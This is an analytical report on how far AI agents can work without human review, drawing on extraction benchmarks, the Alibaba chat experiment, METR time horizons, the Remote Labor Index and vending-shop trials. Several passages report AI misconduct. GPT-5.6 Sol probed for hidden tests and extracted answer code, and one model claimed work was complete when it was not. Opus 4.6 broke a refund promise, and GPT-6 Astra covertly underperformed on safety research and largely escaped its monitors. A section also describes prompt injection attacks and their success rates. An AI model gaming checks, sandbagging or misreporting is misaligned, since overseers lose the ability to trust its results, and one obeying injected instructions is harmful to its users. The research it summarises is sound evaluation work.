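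Older invoice-reading software depended on a regular layout because it found numbers by their position on the page, while language models can find them by their meaning, according to *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026). *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about insurance claims, where one model can handle many document formats and writing styles without a separate set-up for each. Language models clearly reduce the need for a fixed input format, but it is less clear that they keep the error rate known and steady.

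### From an email to a form

Suppose a supplier sends a furniture maker this email: "The 14th won't work for order 7731. We can send 300 of the 500 brackets on the 21st and the rest a week later." The furniture maker wants the change in its planning system, which stores an order number, an item, a quantity and a delivery date. A language model can fill in that record as follows:

1. The firm writes a schema, which lists the fields, the type of value each one takes and a short description of what belongs there.
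2. Software splits the email and the schema into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and passes them to the model. For a scanned contract or a computer screen, the model can start from an image instead.
3. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
4. Other software rules out the tokens that would break the schema. In the date field, for example, only digits and hyphens in the right places remain. The system then picks from what is left.
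5. The system repeats the last two steps until the record is complete, and the planning software loads it.

The fourth step is constrained decoding. According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), it makes the output conform perfectly to a predefined structure, and companies such as OpenAI have built it into their services.

In this case the model might return a record with order 7731, brackets, 500, and the 21st. Every value is valid, but the record is wrong because only 300 brackets will arrive that day. The schema has room for only one quantity and one date, so no record in this format could have been right. The firm could change the schema to allow several deliveries per order, but it would have to anticipate the need before the email arrived.

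### A valid form with wrong answers in it

A language model's output can be in a valid format and still have the wrong content. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this on tool calls, which are structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to look up an order. Two of the model families tested, Llama and Mistral, already produced a valid format every time, and constrained decoding, which restricts output to a valid format, did not improve their accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of calls in a valid format by 15.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 5.5, which suggests that about two thirds of the repaired calls were still wrong.

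*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) also found that format errors disappeared in small models but 13 content errors remained, even after the scoring ignored harmless differences such as a missing period in "TechCorp Inc." Forcing a format may also make the content worse. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which strict formats reduced models' ability to reason.

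Constrained decoding can also remove a useful sign of error. In the million-step puzzle experiment, Meyerson and colleagues threw away badly formatted answers because those answers were more likely to be wrong. A system that forces every answer into the right format loses that sign, so the firm needs another way to find doubtful answers, such as checking the record against the original order.

### What happened in deployed systems

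A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba gives unusually good evidence because the company assigned workers at random. In August 2024, it had 302 customer service workers supervise an AI agent on some of their chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the 680,676 chats.

Alibaba sorted customers' chats before giving any to the agent, and only 5.8% of them concerned issues standardized enough for it. Customers could use their own words, but the company still limited the range of problems the agent received. The agent handled 11,069 of these chats, with the results below. The last three columns compare them with similar chats that people handled from start to finish.

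| How the chat went | Share | Time taken | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 64.6% less | No clear change | Down 0.86 |
| Software found the issue was beyond the agent | 44.1% | 19.1% more | No clear change | No clear change |
| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | 9.5% more | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
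| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% more | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |

If those shares held for the whole service, the agent would finish about 2% of all chats on its own. Customers were no more likely to return after those chats than after chats with people, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as well, but they liked the experience much less. The agent ran on a 2024 model, and a current one would probably finish far more chats. The finding that 44.1% of the chats went beyond the agent's abilities, even though Alibaba had selected them as standardized, will stay relevant longer.

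A more recent and more favorable case is a university examination described in *Explain Your Code* (2026), in which an AI examiner questioned 247 students in 546 sittings, in two languages. The process was fully automated, with no staff in the room and no human review of grades before the system recorded them. The model cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average. Running the system took a teaching assistant about 40 hours, while a human examiner would have needed about 146.

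Students filed 23 appeals against 461 graded examinations, or 5%. Thirteen came from a single recurring error, which the course staff corrected for every student affected. Appeals are a poor measure of accuracy, because few students complain about a grade that is too high. Even so, the case shows that a firm or university can sometimes accept free-form answers without reviewing each decision. It helped that staff could reverse a bad grade and had limited the subject matter beforehand by reviewing the topics the examiner could ask about, which took two or three hours per exercise.

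Insurance claims are harder because the claimant decides what the claim is about. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained models on millions of past warranty claims to read a free-text account of a fault and recommend a corrective action in a fixed format. In about 80% of the test cases, the recommendation was nearly identical to the action on record. Some of the other 20% may also have been acceptable. If half of them were wrong, a reviewer caught half of the errors, and each review cost $5, review would save money once the average error cost more than $100, as many repairs would. Mo and colleagues designed the system to speed up claims adjusters' decisions, which is a sensible use of it under these assumptions.

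### Long documents and blank fields

Benchmarks cover more kinds of document than these deployments do. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents of 67 types, including invoices, tax forms and bankruptcy filings. Each system received a document and a schema and had to return the right values. A product sold by the company that ran the test had the best score, 95.6%, and cost 8.1 cents a page, but a coding agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close behind at 93.6%, for 27.8 cents a page.

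A single accuracy figure can mislead because it depends on the mix of documents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages but 27.9% on those of more than 50, in which models often stopped before the end of a long list. If 95% of a firm's documents were short and 5% were long, the model's average score would be 84.9%. If a new client then raised the share of long documents to 30%, the same model's average would fall to 69.9%. The winning product scored 96.6% on short documents and 94.4% on long ones, so the same change would lower its average by less than one percentage point. A firm may value this stability more than a slightly higher average.

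Crowded forms caused a different error, in which a system invented a value for a blank field. Missing list entries and invented dates still fit the schema, so they would not trigger an alarm. Zhang and colleagues therefore also scored whether systems could point to where on the page they found each value. A reviewer who can see the source at once needs less time per document, which makes review cheaper, though the values may still be wrong.

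The test also contained less ambiguity than real mail does. When a field had more than one defensible reading, Zhang and colleagues rewrote its description until the systems agreed. A firm can clarify its own field descriptions in the same way, but it can't rewrite an unclear letter from a customer.

### Consistency across repeats and rewordings

Customers with the same problem will describe it in different ways, and a firm needs the system to treat them alike. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model is shown a photograph and has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly.

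The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. Even these models therefore made at least one error in about one family in seven. They could solve every family when given several tries, so their errors were lapses rather than missing abilities, and a firm could not avoid them by sending certain types of case to people.

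Ordinary business emails should produce fewer lapses than this, because Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions around one that at least one of five test models had got wrong. Images also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Weakness with images matters more for an agent that works from scans or screenshots than for one that reads emails. But every question took a single exchange, so the scores don't include errors that build up over many steps.

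The best models' results are also a poor guide to how consistent other models are. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A firm that picks a cheaper model for high-volume work would need to measure that model's consistency itself.

### Recognizing a case that is out of range

Older systems often stopped when they could not handle a case, because the data did not fit. This was a crude safeguard that required no extra work. A language model removes it because it can produce a plausible answer to almost anything, so the system now has to detect when it cannot handle a case.

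An agent's ability to recognize unusual cases can matter more than its accuracy on ordinary ones. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 letters a day, of which 50 are unusual, such as a legal threat or a request that no policy covers. The agent passes 45 of these to employees and mishandles the other five, at a cost of $2,000 each, or $10,000 a day. It also gets 1% of the 950 ordinary letters wrong, at $50 each, or $475 a day. Halving the ordinary errors would save about $240 a day, while spotting one more unusual letter a day would save $2,000. Having employees read another 100 ordinary letters a day, at $15 each, would therefore be worth the $1,500 if it caught one more unusual letter.

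*Inference for Reasoning Models* found that models differ widely in how well they refrain from tool calls they should not make. The models that invented values for blank fields in Zhang and colleagues' test had a similar weakness, since they should have left those fields empty.

At Alibaba, separate software monitored the agent's chats for trouble. When it detected early that a problem was beyond the agent, the worker who took over kept quality as high as in chats handled entirely by people. When it reacted only to a customer's frustration, usually late in the chat, customers gave much lower ratings and came back more often. Wang and colleagues also found that workers put less effort into those chats, perhaps because they thought the customer was already lost.

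Firms cannot easily measure how well a system recognizes unusual cases before they put it into use. A firm can collect unusual letters from its archive and count how many the agent refers to a person, but the archive does not contain the kinds of letter that nobody has sent yet. Medical imaging software that loses accuracy at a new hospital has a related problem, because it keeps giving answers about images unlike those its developers tested.

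### Instructions from strangers

Open inputs also let outsiders try to give an agent orders. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in material that an agent processes during a task. For example, an email that the agent is asked to summarize might contain an instruction to send the company's recent messages to an outsider. The attack works if the agent obeys the instruction as if its user had written it. The danger is greatest when the agent can both read private data and take actions.

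*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition with $40,000 in prizes, which AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes supported. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how often attacks succeed in practice, because the contestants knew more about their targets than a real attacker usually would.

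Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. When Anthropic ran a later set of attacks from the same source against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best model from another company and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

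A low success rate per attempt offers less protection when attackers can keep trying. In Anthropic's coding tests, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 worked when the model could reason first, but attackers given 200 attempts at each scenario succeeded at least once in 13 of 40. Software that screened incoming text cut this to four scenarios.

Extra safeguards made the most difference in web browsing. Without them, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. With one safeguard that screens incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions, none succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that this result depends on those safeguards and that OpenAI had said prompt injection might never be fully solved.

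There is good reason to doubt that any measured rate will last. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found that a more capable automated attacker could reliably mislead models that had looked robust in public tests. They had switched off the extra protections around Google's models, so the result applies only to the models themselves. Still, it means that a model's resistance can fall without any change to the model, as attackers get better tools.

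Prompt injection differs from ordinary error because attackers choose their methods. Software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. A firm using it could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 2,000 future attempts would succeed, but only if future attackers were just like the past ones. Willison notes that 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one would fail. He advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

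A fixed output format does help here. If the model that reads the supplier's email can only fill in four fields, hidden text in the email can't make it send files to anyone. An attacker could still make it enter a false quantity or date, so the planning software would need to check the values. The restriction also removes much of what makes an agent useful, since the model can't search the files or write the reply.

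### What the condition now requires

Firms no longer need senders to use a standard format, but they still need a system that behaves predictably on the cases it will receive. Standard formats used to secure much of that predictability before a case arrived. When inputs aren't standardized, the firm has to show by testing that the system is stable.

The furniture maker could start with 300 past emails whose correct records it knows. It would reword each one several ways, run every version more than once, and count an email as a success only if all the answers were right. It would report the results separately for each type of email, so it could recalculate the average when the mix changed. It would also include emails that the system should refer to a person, and some with harmless planted instructions to check whether the system followed them. After launch, it would watch for new types of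 email and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model.

Delivery changes could probably pass such a test, because there are only so many ways to change a delivery. Supply contracts are less likely to pass. A model may copy every clause into the right field without establishing what an unfamiliar clause would cost the firm in a dispute. The range of possible clauses has no clear limit, so the firm can't test a fair sample in advance, and the error rate remains unknown even though the model can read the contracts.

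## How agents score on speed, volume, feedback and variation in results

An agent can read every email correctly and still respond in the wrong way. How easily the firm can find out depends on the job. For example, one agent might answer a support ticket from a customer whose headphones won't charge. Another might run a small online shop for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and handling complaints. A third might write a strategy for a toothbrush maker that wants to enter Brazil.

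| Condition | Support ticket | Small shop | Market strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time for review | No, except in live chat | No | No |
| High volume | Yes | Only in its small steps | No |
| Small bounded loss | Yes, if refunds have a cap | Partly, if the agent cannot borrow or sign contracts | No |
| Fast outcome feedback | Partly | Yes for sales, no for reputation | No |

These scores are judgments about a typical case. None of the three jobs has standardized inputs, though the ticket comes closest because most customers write about a few common problems.

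### Enough time, but too much to read

All three jobs leave time for review, so the simplest reason for removing it, a lack of time, doesn't apply. A customer who emails about headphones can wait an hour, the shop can usually change a price tomorrow, and the toothbrush maker expects to wait weeks. Live chat is an exception, but a short delay there annoys the customer and still leaves the answer useful, while in fast trading it would destroy the trade's whole value.

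Volume is a bigger obstacle to review, because a firm can run many agents at once and each takes many steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how the company's staff use coding agents. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If each step cost 10 cents, that would pay for 230,000 steps, and reading them at ten seconds each would take 80 people a full working day.

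A bank can't read a million payments a day either, but the payments are alike and each has its own outcome, so the bank can calculate an error rate. The 230,000 steps might belong to a dozen projects, in which case the firm would have only twelve results to learn from and still have far too much to read.

### How long it takes to notice a worse agent

Suppose a model update doubles an agent's error rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, a firm needs to know the outcomes of n decisions before the update and n after it, where

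n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new error rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 2,300 decisions. The table uses invented volumes to show how long different kinds of work would take to produce that many outcomes after the update.

| Work | Volume | Time to reach 2,300 |
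|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 1,000,000 a day | 3 minutes |
| Support tickets | 2,000 a day | 28 hours |
| A shop's orders to suppliers | 1,000 a year | 2.3 years |
| Market strategies | 50 a year | 46 years |

In each row, the update causes about 23 extra errors before the firm has enough data. At $60 each, the payment errors cost the bank about $1,400. If a bad strategy costs a client $200,000, 23 bad strategies cost $4.6 million.

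The table assumes that the firm learns each outcome immediately. A delay matters most at high volume. If the bank learned of each wrong payment 30 days late, the update would cause another 300,000 errors, costing $18 million. Delay matters less to a consultancy that writes 50 strategies a year, which would wait decades for enough results even if every client reported back the next day.

A firm that already knows its old error rate precisely needs only about 980 decisions after the update, but at 50 strategies a year that still takes about 20 years. A larger change, such as a rise from 10% to 20%, would take only about 200 strategies to detect. That is still four years, and the firm would have replaced the model several times by then.

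The firm can avoid the wait for support tickets by testing the new model on several thousand old ones before the update goes live, as lenders did with old loans. Old strategies are far less useful for testing a model. A toothbrush launch may fail because a rival cut its prices, and nobody can see how the product would have sold under a different plan.

### Errors over many steps

Long jobs give an agent more chances to fail. If it has a 99% chance of completing each step, its chance of completing all of them is 37% over 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and below 1% over 500.

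This arithmetic treats every mistake as fatal. People make mistakes throughout long jobs and still finish them, because they notice many of the mistakes and fix them. An agent can do the same. It might order 500 phone cases when it meant 50, read the supplier's confirmation, see that the total is ten times too high, cancel the order and place it again. If e is the chance of a mistake at each step and s is the share of mistakes that the agent repairs, its chance of completing n steps becomes

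(1 − e(1 − s))ⁿ.

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it completes a 100-step job 37% of the time when it repairs none of its mistakes, 61% when it repairs half, and 90% when it repairs 90%. The agent that repairs 90% completes a 1,000-step job 37% of the time, as often as the agent that repairs none completes a 100-step job. Better recovery can therefore let an agent do longer jobs even if it makes mistakes just as often.

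But an agent can repair a mistake only if something reveals it and the agent is able to undo it. The supplier's confirmation revealed the mistake, and the right to cancel let the agent undo it. In the market strategy, the agent might overestimate how many Brazilian households would buy an electric toothbrush. It would then choose the factory, price and advertising budget to suit the wrong number, and nothing in the finished document would look wrong. So when feedback on outcomes is slow, the agent often gets little feedback during the work as well.

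### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit, produces the best-known measurements of agents on long tasks. It gives agents tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which the curve predicts success half the time. At the 80% horizon, it predicts success 80% of the time. Both horizons measure how difficult a task an agent can handle, and the agent usually works several times faster than a person.

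Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 6, 2026:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
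| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The length of task that agents can complete with 50% success has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that success rate, Opus 4.6 could handle tasks twice as long as GPT-5.2 could, but only slightly longer ones at 80%. The 80% figure is more useful for deciding whether to review an agent's work, though it is still not a very demanding standard. If a review costs $15 and catches half of the failures, at 80% success it pays for itself once the average failure costs more than $150.

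Many firms would want an agent to succeed 99% of the time. METR doesn't report the task length at which agents reach that rate (the 99% horizon), because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the fitted curve for the early Mythos Preview held at 99%, its horizon would be between three and four minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, and at the same doubling rate the 99% horizon would pass an hour in about a year and a half.

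That extrapolation is shaky because the curve fits short tasks badly. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) re-analyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in them could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

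The measurements also suggest that an agent's risk of failure depends on more than the length of the task. If an agent ran the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. In the table, it is between a tenth and a quarter, probably because agents find some tasks much harder than others of the same length. In an example from METR, an agent using GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This agent therefore fell between the two cases described earlier, in which failures are either confined to certain tasks or equally likely on any task.

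### From test tasks to real work

METR's original tasks can no longer reliably measure the strongest recent models. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, even after doubling the number in January, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. On November 20, 2026, it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at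 grading philosophical arguments.

Designing a useful test is more like writing a market strategy than fixing a program, because both require deciding what matters before starting. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, but noted that all three focus on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check an answer. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to other work.

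Results inside AI companies are also uneven. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that METR-style forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the same models. The extrapolated estimates of how long a task the models could complete with 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

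Naam also responds to several objections, including that Anthropic may be further ahead and that some internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could make an agent's measured horizon much too short. If nobody could have completed 15% of the tasks, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Impossible tasks probably don't account for the whole gap, though, because real work is also messier than METR's tasks, and METR found that agents do worse as tasks get messier.

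### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are a better guide to varied commercial work. The Remote Labor Index contains 240 of them in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. A typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work, which human evaluators compare with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

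The best rate was 2.5% at launch in October 2025. In the newest results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Claude Fable 5 a rate of 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the jump to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the current rate may well be higher.

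An improvement of more than sixfold in under a year is very fast, but a client who received all 240 of Fable 5's projects without review would still have to reject 202. If every project had used the maximum budget of $150, each acceptable one would have cost about $950 in AI work. The actual cost was lower because many projects used less than the maximum, but the client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable projects.

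Projects that took professionals longer were not harder for the agents, whereas METR finds that longer software tasks are harder. A firm therefore could not use the number of steps or the hours saved to predict which projects it could automate. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes but could not transcribe music that a skilled person would write down quickly.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents were too optimistic about their own work. Having a separate agent inspect each result as a demanding client would, and send it back for changes, improved recovery from errors and led to better results. However, the reviewing agent can only request fixes for faults it detects.

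Even a much higher score would leave some doubt about whether agents can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already decided what the client needs, and in the toothbrush example that decision is much of the job.

### Running a business for months

Running a shop tests whether an agent can stay consistent, because today's prices and orders determine what the agent can do next month. Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, puts an agent in charge of a vending machine, with $500 in starting cash and a daily fee to pay. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices.

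In the original version, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, more than the one human participant, but its worst run ended below the $500 it started with. Some agents forgot orders or assumed that goods had arrived when they had not. One of them then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns were not clearly linked to agents running out of memory for earlier events, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

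Later models were far more stable. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished a harder version, which lasts a simulated year, with an average of about $8,000. Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy could make roughly $63,000.

Project Vend applied the idea to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, a Claude model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. By December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the losses. One of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This supports the view that redesigning work can replace some human review.

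The agent still came close to serious errors. It was ready to agree a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. The shop's cash would have limited the loss on a bad batch of snacks, but not the consequences of an illegal contract. Sales figures would not have revealed the mistake.

### Passing the available test

Fast feedback can still mislead, because it usually measures a substitute for what the firm cares about, and an agent can do well on the substitute alone. The simplest example is an agent's own report that it has finished. In 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the problems.

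Agents sometimes find ways to pass a test without doing the task. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in early submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) counted these attempts as failures and got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three figures reliable. A firm that recorded only whether the tests passed would be counting such attempts as successes, as the highest figure does.

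One project in the Remote Labor Index required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have approved the work, and a builder would have discovered the problem later.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the project files. The team had set the judge's threshold so that its overall acceptance rate matched people's on earlier models. But on newer models it accepted far too many projects, including 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, people rejected more than half of the work it approved. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a firm could use such a judge to choose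 between two agents but not to decide whether either could work without review.

In the vending simulation, the score is the final bank balance. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date snack, then decided not to pay it because keeping the money raised the balance. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize that balance, and there were signs that it had identified the shop as a simulation. In a real shop with the same instructions, keeping the money would have slightly improved that week's accounts, but the shop might have lost the customer months later.

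An agent may also work below its ability without anyone noticing. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed it.

The market strategy has the weakest signals of the three jobs. The client can judge within a day whether the document is clear and well argued, but an agent can learn to write clear, persuasive documents that are wrong about Brazil. One remedy is to require forecasts that the client can check soon, such as first-month sales in a single trial city at two prices. The client should choose the forecasts, because an agent could pick easy ones that have little to do with whether the launch will succeed.

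## Software engineering, the work in which agents come closest to the conditions

A programmer who changes a website can often find out within minutes whether the change works, while a toothbrush maker may wait a year to learn whether its strategy for Brazil was sound. The programmer can also usually undo a change that doesn't work. Programmers developed the tools for checking and undoing changes over decades to catch their own mistakes, and the same tools now catch many of the mistakes coding agents make.

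### One change, from request to live system

Suppose an online shop shows delivery times in the warehouse's time zone, and customers complain. A manager asks a coding agent to show them in the customer's time zone instead. The change then goes through six stages:

1. **Request.** The manager writes a sentence or two about what the site should do.
2. **Writing.** The agent edits a copy of the shop's code. Version control, software that records every edit, keeps the old version.
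3. **Testing.** Automated tests run the new code on set examples, such as an order from Tokyo, and compare the results with the right answers.
4. **Review.** The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposal to add its edits to the main code. Traditionally, another programmer reads it and either merges it, meaning accepts it, or asks for changes.
5. **Staged release.** The shop gives the new version to a small share of customers and watches for trouble before giving it to everyone.
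6. **Rollback.** If something goes wrong, the shop switches back to the old version.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time for review | Not met | Customers can wait a day for the change |
| High volume | Met at busy firms | Agents can propose dozens of changes a day |
| Small bounded loss | Mostly met | Staged release and rollback limit the damage, except to stored data |
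| Fast outcome feedback | Mostly met | Tests take minutes, but some faults stay hidden for years |
| Standardized inputs | Partly met | Code follows a fixed grammar, but the request is in ordinary English |

Staged release limits the loss, but it also limits how much the shop learns. Suppose the shop takes 100,000 orders a day, earns $10 on each, and the new version blocks one order in five. If every customer gets it, the shop loses about $8,300 in an hour. If 1% get it, the shop loses only $83 in an hour, but it sees about 33 orders from that group instead of 42, a drop that could easily be chance. If 10% get it, the shop loses about $830 in an hour and sees about 333 orders instead of 417, a drop that is very unlikely to be chance. So the shop has to risk a somewhat larger loss to get fast feedback.

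### Where the fit ends

The request is the weakest point because it can be ambiguous. "The customer's time zone" could mean the zone where the customer lives or the zone of the delivery address, and these differ when someone in London sends a gift to New York. If the agent picks the wrong meaning and also writes the tests, the tests will pass. When OpenAI examined coding benchmarks built from real projects, it found that the task descriptions, the accepted code and the tests did not always match, because the people involved had often settled the details in long discussions. Jarmak adds that a reviewer who sees passing tests and a short list of edits may not know whether the tests covered the behavior that mattered.

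Security flaws are hard to catch for a different reason. Tests mostly check that a program does what it should, while a security flaw is something extra that it allows. For example, the time-zone change might let one customer look up another's address by altering a web link. Ordinary customers wouldn't notice and orders would continue as normal, so a staged release would look successful. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) reviews older research in which about 40% of AI-written programs in security-sensitive scenarios were vulnerable, and people with AI help wrote less secure code while feeling more confident about it. Current models are much better programmers, so the 40% figure is out of date, but there is still a delay before such flaws are discovered.

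Poor maintainability, meaning code that is hard to change, also takes a long time to show. If a month of careless edits makes later work 3% slower, nobody is likely to notice, but after two years at that rate, each change takes about twice as long. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a paper on how coding agents can lower code quality, cites research finding that the coding tool Cursor sped up work on open-source projects in the short term but made their code more complex in the long term.

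Changes to live data can't always be rolled back. Suppose the agent also converts the delivery times of two million stored orders and gets some of them wrong. Switching back to the old code leaves the wrong times in place. If the shop notices at noon and restores a backup from midnight, it loses the morning's 50,000 orders. A careful programmer would keep the change reversible by storing the new times alongside the old ones and deleting the old ones weeks later, but someone has to plan this before the conversion.

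### How much freedom users give coding agents

The best public data on how people supervise coding agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models.

At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

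Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Individual actions would then be fully automated, while a person supervised the work as a whole. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who distrust the agent may quit long before their 750th session. Interruptions also don't always mean the user caught a mistake. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

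Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in the wider sample, and no other field had more than a few percent. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. A Claude model made these judgments from limited context, and Anthropic found that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The sample counts actions rather than jobs, so coding agents that edit files hundreds of times make up a large share of it.

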